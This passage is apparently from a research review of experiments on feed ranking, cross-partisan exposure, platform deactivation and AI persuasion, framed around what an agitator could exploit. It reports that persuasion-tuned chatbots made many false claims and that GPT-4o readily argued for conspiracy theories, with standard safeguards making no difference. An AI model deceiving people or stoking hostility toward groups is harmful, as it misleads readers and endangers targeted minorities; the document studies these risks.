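| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 (chronological feed) | The order of posts | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | Whether reshared posts appeared | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | The order of posts and the accounts they came from | −0.004 SD and 0.002 SD on a combined index |
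| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | The number of hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.48 degrees colder with more |

Changing the order of posts in a feed changes many things at once. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organizations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while those from political activists were 27% more common and those from entertainment accounts 22% more common. Activists' posts may make people angrier at the other party, but entertainment posts take up space that political posts might have filled. Political posts made up 50% of the ranked feed and 47% of the chronological one, so the total hostility a reader saw could have stayed almost the same.

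Selecting posts by source has a similar problem, because it includes posts that have no bearing on how people feel about the other party. Removing all reshares, for example, removes photographs of floods along with furious attacks. Reducing posts from like-minded people, which another team did on Facebook in 2020 without affecting polarization, also affects both kinds of post. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by content, so far less of their treatment went to irrelevant posts.

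Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gave this explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025). In his view, adjusting people's exposure to different political views often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. It is the best available account, but the experiments also differed in other ways that could matter:

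- **Timing.** Piccardi and colleagues worked during a presidential campaign, in the weeks around an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal. Gauthier and colleagues chose a summer without a national election. The Meta experiments, however, also took place during an election and found nothing.
- **Delay.** One week of unusual posts may startle people in a way that seven weeks don't. If users get used to a more hostile feed, Piccardi's result could be a temporary reaction, and Gauthier's the state that people settle into.
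- **Measurement.** A question about the other party alone is more sensitive than an index that includes party identification.
- **Platform.** Facebook users see more of their friends and family, and X is more political. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, whom Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, quotes, warn that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

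Of these, delay matters most for a deliberate campaign. If people adapt to hostile posts, an agitator would have to keep showing them more just to hold their feelings where they are. An experiment could settle whether people adapt by keeping the extra hostile posts in their feeds for several months and asking about their feelings every week, but an ethics board might well refuse to let researchers expose people to more hostility for that long.

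### Whether ranking favours hostile posts

A campaign gains a good deal if platforms show its posts to more people unprompted. The most direct test is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, in which Milli and colleagues reported that Twitter's ranking showed users more animosity than a chronological feed would have. They recruited 806 users in February 2023 and collected the posts that Twitter's ranking selected for them and those that a chronological feed would have shown. The users rated the posts themselves, and the results were similar when GPT-4 did the labelling.

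Ranking amplified anger even more than animosity. Posts in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological feed, and among political posts the difference was 0.75 SD. Readers also said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. This result isn't comparable with Piccardi's, even though it looks larger, because Milli and colleagues asked how individual posts made people feel, and that feeling can fade soon after reading.

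People did not particularly want the political posts that the ranking algorithm showed them. When Milli and colleagues reordered posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and less hostility toward the other side, though possibly also fewer opinions from that side. So the popularity of hostile posts doesn't show that people like them, since the posts may just be hard to scroll past.

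Hostile posts seem to attract reactions. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about the political outgroup were especially likely to draw comments and "angry" reactions on Facebook. Facebook had announced that it would give comments and reactions more weight when ranking posts to bring people closer together, but the researchers point out that the change may have promoted hostile posts instead. The evidence is less clear on X, where Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking could therefore spread hostility partly by favouring political posts, many of which are hostile.

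Other experiments have tested whether platforms lose business when toxic posts are hidden. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran one with 742 people in the summer of 2022, which one of them describes in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from some participants on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. These participants spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw fewer advertisements there. The mix of topics hardly changed, so they weren't just losing interest because political posts had disappeared.

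The platforms' ranking systems didn't adjust either. They kept selecting as much toxic content for these users as for the control group, even though the users could no longer see or react to most of it. Users with cleaner feeds also wrote less toxic posts, which suggests that some online toxicity is imitation. However, toxic content isn't necessarily divisive, or the reverse. A toxic comment may insult only one person's appearance, while a polite article can present a whole religion as a danger.

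The published version of Piccardi's experiment fits with this better than the preprint did. The preprint reported no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the version in *Science* reports that people with fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports small drops in time spent and likes. A platform that removed hostile posts would probably lose a little engagement, so an agitator can count on platforms having a reason to hesitate.

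Ranking may also change what people believe about other people. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Users with an engagement-based feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But during the experiment they didn't post, like or share differently from users with other feeds. These results partly support the idea that a swarm of fake accounts could make contempt look normal.

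### Posts by people and posts by AI

All of these experiments moved, added or hid posts that were already circulating. None tested posts that AI wrote to divide people. Some of the existing posts may have come from bots, but no team compared bot posts with posts by people.

A post written to increase hostility could do more harm than the ones in Piccardi's experiment, because its author could tailor it to a particular reader or have dozens of accounts repeat it in different words. It could also easily do less. Piccardi and colleagues chose their posts from the most hostile of those that X had recently recommended to people with similar politics, so the posts had already been ranked above most others. The extension then put them directly into participants' feeds. Most posts by new accounts never reach somebody's feed.

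The hostility in these experiments was also between American Democrats and Republicans, who have disliked each other for years and already saw about 17 hostile posts a day. Four more might affect them less than people who rarely think about the group under attack, or might affect them more because partisans already care about the conflict and are ready to believe the worst. Nobody can predict from partisans' thermometer ratings how a town would respond to a week of invented stories about its Muslim or Roma residents.

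## Does meeting the other side, or leaving social media, change hostility?

The posts that Piccardi and colleagues added to people's feeds were probably attacks on the other party by the reader's own side. A campaign could also show people the opponents' own arguments, hoping to anger or frighten them into disliking the opponents. This plan relies on a "backfire effect", in which people hold a view more firmly after meeting an argument against it. The best-known field evidence for backfire comes from Twitter and concerns opinions about policy. Experiments that measured dislike have found that ordinary news from the other side makes people slightly less hostile or has no detectable effect.

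### Paying people to follow an opposing bot

For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Bail, Argyle and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans in October 2017, all of whom visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group of them $11 to follow an automated account (a bot) for a month. Participants didn't know when they agreed that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and non-profit groups on the other side of politics. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about what the bot had posted.

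By the end, Republicans assigned to the liberal bot were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than other Republicans, or about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats assigned to the conservative bot became 0.02 points more liberal, which can't be distinguished from no change.

The paper also gives a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every question about the bot's posts. This is largely the same change divided among fewer people. An average rise of 0.12 points across the 316 assigned Republicans adds up to about 38 points. That is about 0.2 points each if it all came from the 181 who followed the bot throughout, or about 0.7 each if it all came from the 53 who answered every question. The larger figure is right only if reading some of the posts had no effect on anyone, which is hard to believe.

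The scale combined ten statements about policy issues, so a higher score doesn't mean that Republicans liked Democrats less. Bail and colleagues also could not tell why views had moved. Participants may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from political elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. The liberal bot also retweeted more women and members of racial and ethnic minorities, and the team could not rule out that this made Republicans more conservative.

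Other evidence for backfire is also shaky. Much of it came from survey experiments in which people held a false belief more strongly after reading a correction, but Bail and colleagues note that two later studies failed to reproduce those results.

### Ordinary news from the other side

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) describes a Facebook experiment that measured both policy opinions and dislike. In early 2018, Levy offered randomly chosen American users subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. Nobody was paid to subscribe, and about half of those offered subscriptions accepted at least one. About two months later, 17,635 of the 37,494 participants completed a second survey.

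People offered the other side's outlets rated the two parties 0.58 degrees closer together on a feeling thermometer than people offered their own side's outlets did. That figure includes people who didn't subscribe; for those who subscribed because of the offer, the effect was 0.96 degrees. These results are only marginally significant, but a broader index of attitudes toward the parties also improved, by 0.03 standard deviations for everyone assigned and 0.06 for subscribers. The improvement came from warmer attitudes toward the opposing party, so hostility did fall. Policy opinions barely moved, and Levy found no sign that the offers backfired with liberals or conservatives.

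In the first two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw only 31 extra posts from them, in feeds of more than 2,300 posts. People offered their own side's outlets saw 64 extra posts, partly because Facebook's algorithm favoured those outlets. Levy calculates that a feed with equal amounts of news from both sides would narrow the gap by 3.94 degrees, but this does not account for how users and platforms would respond to such a large change.

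Extra news from people's own side did little, which is the more discouraging result for someone trying to divide people. Most of the difference between the two groups came from the opposing news. This finding depends on comparisons with the control group, which are less reliable because people in that group were more likely to finish the experiment. The extra news might have had little effect because people already got much more news from their own side. In two weeks, participants in the control group visited friendly outlets' websites about 13 times and opposing outlets' websites fewer than two times.

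Television gives a much stronger dose of the other side's views. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for a month. Of the roughly 800 people in the experiment, 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR (2022), and those assigned to CNN watched nearly six hours of it a week. *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* found that these viewers learned new things and moderated their attitudes on issues that CNN covered. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute this to partisan channels leaving out information that would hurt their own side.

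This is good evidence against backfire, since committed viewers of one channel moved toward the other side's position after watching many hours of the other side's channel. It is weaker evidence about hatred, because viewers can learn that a politician handled something badly without warming to the people who vote against him. Few partisans would watch the other side's channel without being paid. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media has power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

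*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the 2020 election studies mentioned earlier, tested whether seeing fewer like-minded posts changes people's attitudes. For three months, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of a randomly chosen part of their 23,377 participants. Posts from those sources fell to 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from neutral sources filled most of the space, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and ideological extremity.

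The team could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. A limit that low makes it hard to blame echo chambers for most of America's divisions, but it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in Piccardi's experiment, which was about 0.1 SD by the rough conversion used earlier. To limit ethical concerns, the team reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, so they didn't test what happens when a campaign surrounds someone with more of it.

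| Experiment | What people saw | Policy views | Dislike of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues, Twitter, 2017 | Posts by opposing politicians, commentators and organizations | Republicans 0.12 points more conservative; no clear change among Democrats | Not the main outcome |
| Levy, Facebook, 2018 | Opposing outlets instead of friendly ones | No detectable change | Gap 0.58 degrees narrower |
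| Broockman and Kalla, television, 2020 | CNN instead of Fox News | More moderate on issues CNN covered | Not among the main findings |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook, 2020 | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | No detectable change | No detectable change |

A later experiment is consistent with Levy's. Stray and colleagues tested five feeds during the 2024 election, one of which added posts from 95 credible news organizations with a range of political leanings, matched to topics the user cared about. It was one of only two feeds that significantly reduced polarization on their own.

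Levy suggests that Bail's Republicans reacted differently because opposing politicians and commentators may upset people more than opposing news outlets do. The payments may matter too. A conservative who finds MSNBC infuriating would turn down Levy's offer, but might put up with a liberal bot for $11 and get angrier every day. However, Broockman and Kalla also paid their viewers, who became more moderate, so payment alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

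### The other side at its worst

An agitator would have no reason to show people a fair sample of their opponents. Bail's bots drew at random from 4,176 political accounts, and Levy's outlets published their usual coverage that spring. An agitator would instead look for the cruelest joke about a murdered politician, or the rare activist who wants to abolish the audience's religion, and present either as typical. If no real example was extreme enough, the agitator could use AI to invent one.

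Selection of this kind could plausibly work. Americans overestimate how common extreme views are among members of the opposing party, according to research that Levy cites. Another study he cites found that people become less negative toward individual opponents once they learn those opponents' actual policy positions. Showing people opponents who fit the stereotype should have the opposite effect. It would also create the sense of threat that Brewer sees as a source of hostility.

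None of the experiments on opposing news tested this. Piccardi's comes closest, but its hostile posts probably came from the reader's own side. One of Stray's feeds tried the reverse kind of selection, showing people posts in which liberals or conservatives defied their side's stereotype. That feed did not significantly reduce polarization on its own. A few surprising opponents may be easy to dismiss as exceptions. People might dismiss a few monstrous opponents too, though probably less readily if they already expect the other side to be monstrous.

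Hostility seems to depend more on how the other side behaves than on its disagreement. Polite contact can help even when the opponent isn't real. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking with a chatbot raised warmth toward the other party by 4.3 points.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have also estimated how much social media as a whole adds to hostility by paying people to leave it. Before the 2018 midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues randomly assigned some of 2,897 American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a month (*The welfare effects of social media*, 2020). Levy reports that the gap between their ratings of the two parties narrowed by 2.09 degrees, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Polarization on policy issues fell by 0.10 SD, which was significant. News reports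 that leaving Facebook reduces polarization therefore rest mainly on changes in people's opinions about issues, and much less on changes in how they felt about one another.

A much larger team repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). The team paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week, so the groups differed by about five weeks off the platform.

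Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.062. The estimated reduction from leaving Instagram was 0.030 SD, with an interval that included zero. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Leaving Facebook also had no clear effect on polarization in people's views of groups such as immigrants and minorities.

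If these estimates are right, using Facebook in the last weeks of a bitter election raised the average user's affective polarization by at most 0.06 SD, compared with whatever they would have done instead. American affective polarization has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to Allcott and colleagues. The upper limit therefore equals roughly three years of growth, and the central estimate roughly a year and a half.

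A campaign on Facebook could change hostility more than leaving the platform does, even though the campaign's posts are only a small part of what people see there. Leaving removes political attacks, but it also removes baby photographs, football groups and friendly messages from people who vote differently. If the attacks increase hostility and the other material reduces it, the two effects could nearly cancel out, whereas a campaign could add only attacks. People who left Facebook also spent about ten more minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, where they may have seen some of the same attacks.

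Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) ran a deactivation experiment during France's 2022 presidential election, reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*. They offered 1,117 of 2,246 Facebook users €80 to deactivate their accounts for several weeks. They measured feelings toward parties and ideological groups, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward citizens without an immigrant background and toward citizens of North African and other African origin. Leaving Facebook changed none of these. But compliance may have been poor, as little more than a third of those assigned to leave said midway through that they hadn't checked their feed at all. When the researchers pooled their result with those of the earlier deactivation experiments, the combined effect on polarization was centred on zero.

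### Bosnia and the people one meets offline

One of those earlier experiments found that leaving Facebook made people more hostile. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run in Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2019, during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys there in 1995, and many Serb politicians still deny that it was genocide. The researchers expected many bitter arguments on Facebook that week, and predicted that people who stayed off it would feel better about other ethnic groups.

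People who had deactivated their social media accounts scored 0.24 SD lower on regard for ethnic outgroups than those who stayed. The index included a feeling thermometer, social distance and willingness to cooperate. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.45 SD. Only 353 of the 556 people randomized finished the experiment, 159 of those told to leave and 194 of those told to stay. The two groups still looked similar on recorded characteristics, but the people who dropped out may have differed in unmeasured ways.

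Asimovic and colleagues later compared towns to look for an explanation. The harm from leaving Facebook was concentrated in towns where almost everyone belonged to one ethnic group, and there was no effect in mixed towns. People who left reported spending more time with friends and family. In a town that was almost all Serb, Croat or Bosniak, that could mean a week of hearing relatives' memories of the war and nothing from the other groups, whereas Facebook offered at least some contact with them. This explanation fits the timing, but the team hadn't planned the comparison, and splitting a sample of 353 in two makes chance patterns more likely.

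Three of the four researchers, Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, later tried to reproduce the result in Cyprus, which is divided between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. In *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (2023), they found no overall effect on attitudes toward the other group. The link with offline contacts appeared again, but only among participants from 2021. It is therefore doubtful that the average effect in Bosnia holds generally, but it remains plausible that offline contacts matter.

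If this is right, the same online campaign could have quite different effects in two towns. Where people work beside members of the other group, they can check claims about that group against their own experience. In a segregated town, what people see online may be most of what they know about the other group, so a campaign could do damage by driving that group's friendlier members offline, even if it persuaded no one.

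### Effects that no individual can leave

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society. That makes them reliable for effects that stop at the individual, but hides any effect that reaches everybody. Imagine a platform that has made a whole country 5 degrees colder toward a minority, because politicians compete for attention there, newspapers report what circulates on it and people repeat it at dinner. Suppose that reading the platform directly makes its users another degree colder. A deactivation experiment would then find:

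users (5 + 1 = 6 degrees colder) − people who left (5 degrees colder) = 1 degree.

The result doesn't include the other 5 degrees, because people who leave still vote for the same politicians and eat with the same relatives. The 2020 experiment assigned about 5,400 people to leave Facebook for six weeks. About 231 million people in the United States used it every month, so almost everyone the leavers knew was still there.

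Allcott and colleagues warn about such consequences, which they call "general equilibrium" effects. Broockman and Kalla, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, also say that their experiment was poorly suited to measuring whether partisan channels change what other media cover or how political elites behave. Participants can also influence one another. People in Levy's experiment shared posts from the outlets they had been offered, and if those posts reached someone in the control group, the two groups would become more alike and the measured effect would shrink.

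A deliberate campaign may be most effective when it influences people who then spread hostility themselves. If a fabricated story on a social media platform leads a party leader to denounce a minority on television, the denunciation also reaches viewers who have never used the platform. Stray and colleagues expect changing a whole platform to have a larger effect than their browser extension did, partly because people would adapt their posts to what the new system rewarded.

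The effect these experiments miss could also be small, or in the opposite direction. A platform that brings isolated groups into contact might make a society slightly less hostile overall while making its heaviest users more hostile. Levy also cites research suggesting that the internet may not be the main driver of rising polarization in the United States, based on which age and other demographic groups have polarized. The limits of these experiments justify wide uncertainty, but they don't support any particular large estimate.

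Experiments on whole groups can capture some of the effects that experiments on separate people miss. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest paying groups of friends to leave social media together. In experiments reviewed in *Opinion dynamics* (2025), affective polarization rose after discussion in like-minded groups and fell after discussion in mixed ones. Randomizing whole towns would capture more, but national politicians and news would reach every town in the experiment, and fifty towns give much less statistical precision than 20,000 separate people.

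## How persuasive is AI when people listen to it?

A chatbot that argues a case may hold someone's attention for ten minutes, compared with a few seconds for each post in the feed experiments. In studies of these conversations, a single one moves people's opinion of a policy by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than trained human persuaders do, although most of the change fades within months. This is good evidence that AI can change the minds of people who listen to it, but much weaker evidence about whether it can increase hostility, because nearly all of these studies measured opinions about policies, candidates or facts.

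### How the experiments work

Researchers first ask people how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then assign each person at random to talk with an AI that argues for the statement, or to a control condition, such as a chat with an AI about a harmless topic. Afterwards everyone answers the same question again. If agreement rises from 50 to 61 among people who heard the arguments, and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is

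61 − 51 = 10 points.

This is an average movement along the scale, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Results from experiments with different designs aren't directly comparable, partly because some experiments have no neutral control group. Some compare people who talked to an AI arguing for one candidate with people who talked to an AI arguing for the rival, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of both AIs. Others report only how much people's views changed during the conversation, and some of that change may come from participants wanting to please the researchers.

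### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports by far the largest of these tests, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

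Conversations changed opinions more than written messages did. A 200-word text by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the text moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. A short text therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, and a campaign can show a text to far more people.

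Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from huge amounts of text, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

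The team also trained models to persuade. In the method that worked, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two open models from Meta achieved without it, and made the smaller one about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The big commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. A campaign therefore wouldn't need the largest model, or one whose developer can monitor its use.

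Personalization made the AI only slightly more persuasive. Giving it a participant's opinions, sometimes with details such as age and party, raised the effect by 0.4 points from a base of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the argument around moral values was less effective than the simple instruction, as was imitating the patient, sympathetic conversations of some door-to-door canvassers. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points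 more persuasion.

Many of those claims were false. An AI with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62% when researchers told it to emphasise facts. The training method that made Meta's models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to invent evidence increased its false claims without making it more persuasive.

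The team estimates that combining the best model, instruction, training and personalization would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Such a chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o.

### Candidates in three countries

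A preference between presidential candidates is often harder to change than an opinion on a policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale from one candidate to the other. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the gaps were 10.0 and 9.9 points.

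News coverage often gave a larger figure for the United States. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the average effect of traditional political ads. The 3.9-point figure covers only likely Trump voters, who had the most room to move toward Harris.

The differences between countries probably reflect how settled people's views were. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. Lin and colleagues found their largest effect on a question that most voters had thought about much less, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those who heard arguments for legalisation ended up 22.7 points further toward "yes" than those who heard arguments against it. None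 of these experiments tested whether feelings toward groups work in the same way. If they do, an AI would have more influence over what people think of a newly arrived minority than of a party they have hated for twenty years.

Facts mattered here too. When the researchers told the AI not to use facts and evidence, the gap shrank from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stay truthful.

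More than a month later, people in the American experiment retained about a third of their original shift in candidate preference. This estimate comes from comparing each person's early and later changes. The gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at that point was about a quarter of its original size, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Contests with human experts

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against competitive debaters and professional persuaders. British participants stated their view on one of ten policies and then typed messages to a partner, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten policies. They were also paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

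| Persuader | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points. It also won over 48% of the people who initially opposed its position, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average.

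For coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the quantity of its arguments, not their quality. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Even then, it made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, who averaged fewer than five, but was only as persuasive. On a platform where people read one short post and move on, the AI's advantage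 would be much smaller.

Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Listeners therefore could not be relied on to object to invented stories about a minority, but someone spreading such stories could not expect to be much more persuasive by inventing them.

In another experiment, the team asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. So AI can change behaviour as well as opinions, at least when the act is a small charitable donation that takes little effort. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision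 to donate.

The opinion changes lasted longer, but only slightly. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Together with the earlier follow-ups, this suggests that the AI's effect declined quickly at first and then slowly. If it had kept shrinking by 60% a month, roughly the rate in the first month of the 2025 experiments, almost nothing would have remained after five months.

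### Which models persuade best

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. It counted how many people ended up on the AI's side of an issue, so its percentages can't be compared directly with results reported as points on a scale.

In the first experiment, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. A video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. The video lasted at most a minute, while a typical chatbot wrote about 600 words, so the difference reflects the format as much as who was arguing.

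In the second experiment, the AI argued against whatever view each person held. Compared with a placebo group, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error are wide, but Claude came first and Grok last or nearly last on both issues in both experiments.

Chen and colleagues also found that the instruction to supply information does not make every model more persuasive. When they reused it, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4% to 20.3%, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4% to 11.0%. Across 4,790 conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with how far people moved, but people tended to move less when the chatbot challenged or rebutted them. That may be partly because stubborn people give a chatbot more to rebut.

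The chatbots were better at persuading people to support the immigration and minimum-wage policies than at turning supporters against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26.2% of the people it tried to persuade to support the policies, and turned 11.8% of supporters against them. The two groups were made up of different people, which may explain the gap. But the results don't support the idea that AI is especially good at making people less generous to immigrants.

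Companies have released stronger models since these experiments, and they are probably somewhat more persuasive than the ones tested. The *Science* tests used models up to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the best of which moved opinions by 11.8 points. The AI in the contests with experts, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved them by about 13. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but the gain is small compared with the growth in other abilities over the same period. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025, according to figures cited by Chen and colleagues, and have risen much higher since. Persuasiveness seems unlikely to grow that much, because there are limits to how fast people can read and how far they will change their minds.

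### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

A campaign to turn people against a group may need them to believe false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. The study asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. Each then talked with GPT-4o, which argued for or against the theory.

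| Version of GPT-4o | People | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to remove nearly all safeguards | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first experiment, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The theories ranged from the assassination of John F. Kennedy to COVID-19 and election fraud. People who heard the case for a theory also came to believe more in other conspiracies that the conversation hadn't mentioned. Compared with people who heard a refutation, they rated the AI as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. But refutations caused very large changes in belief more often. Belief fell by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard a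 refutation, and rose by that much in 8% of those who heard the case for a theory.

The rise of 13.7 points equals 1.18 standard deviations (SD), compared with about 0.1 in Piccardi's experiment. Much of the difference comes from the choice of participants. They all began near the middle of the scale, so their scores varied little, with an SD of about 11.6 points. In a population with an SD of 25 points, the same rise would be about 0.55 SD. That is still large, but the participants had said they could be persuaded either way.

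OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. The ordinary model argued for the theories just as readily, and the changes in belief were statistically indistinguishable from those in the first experiment.

A one-paragraph instruction to use only accurate arguments did much more, cutting the rise in belief to 4.8 points and leaving the refutations about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't really do so, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Often it started to argue for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was about two thirds smaller than without the accuracy instruction.

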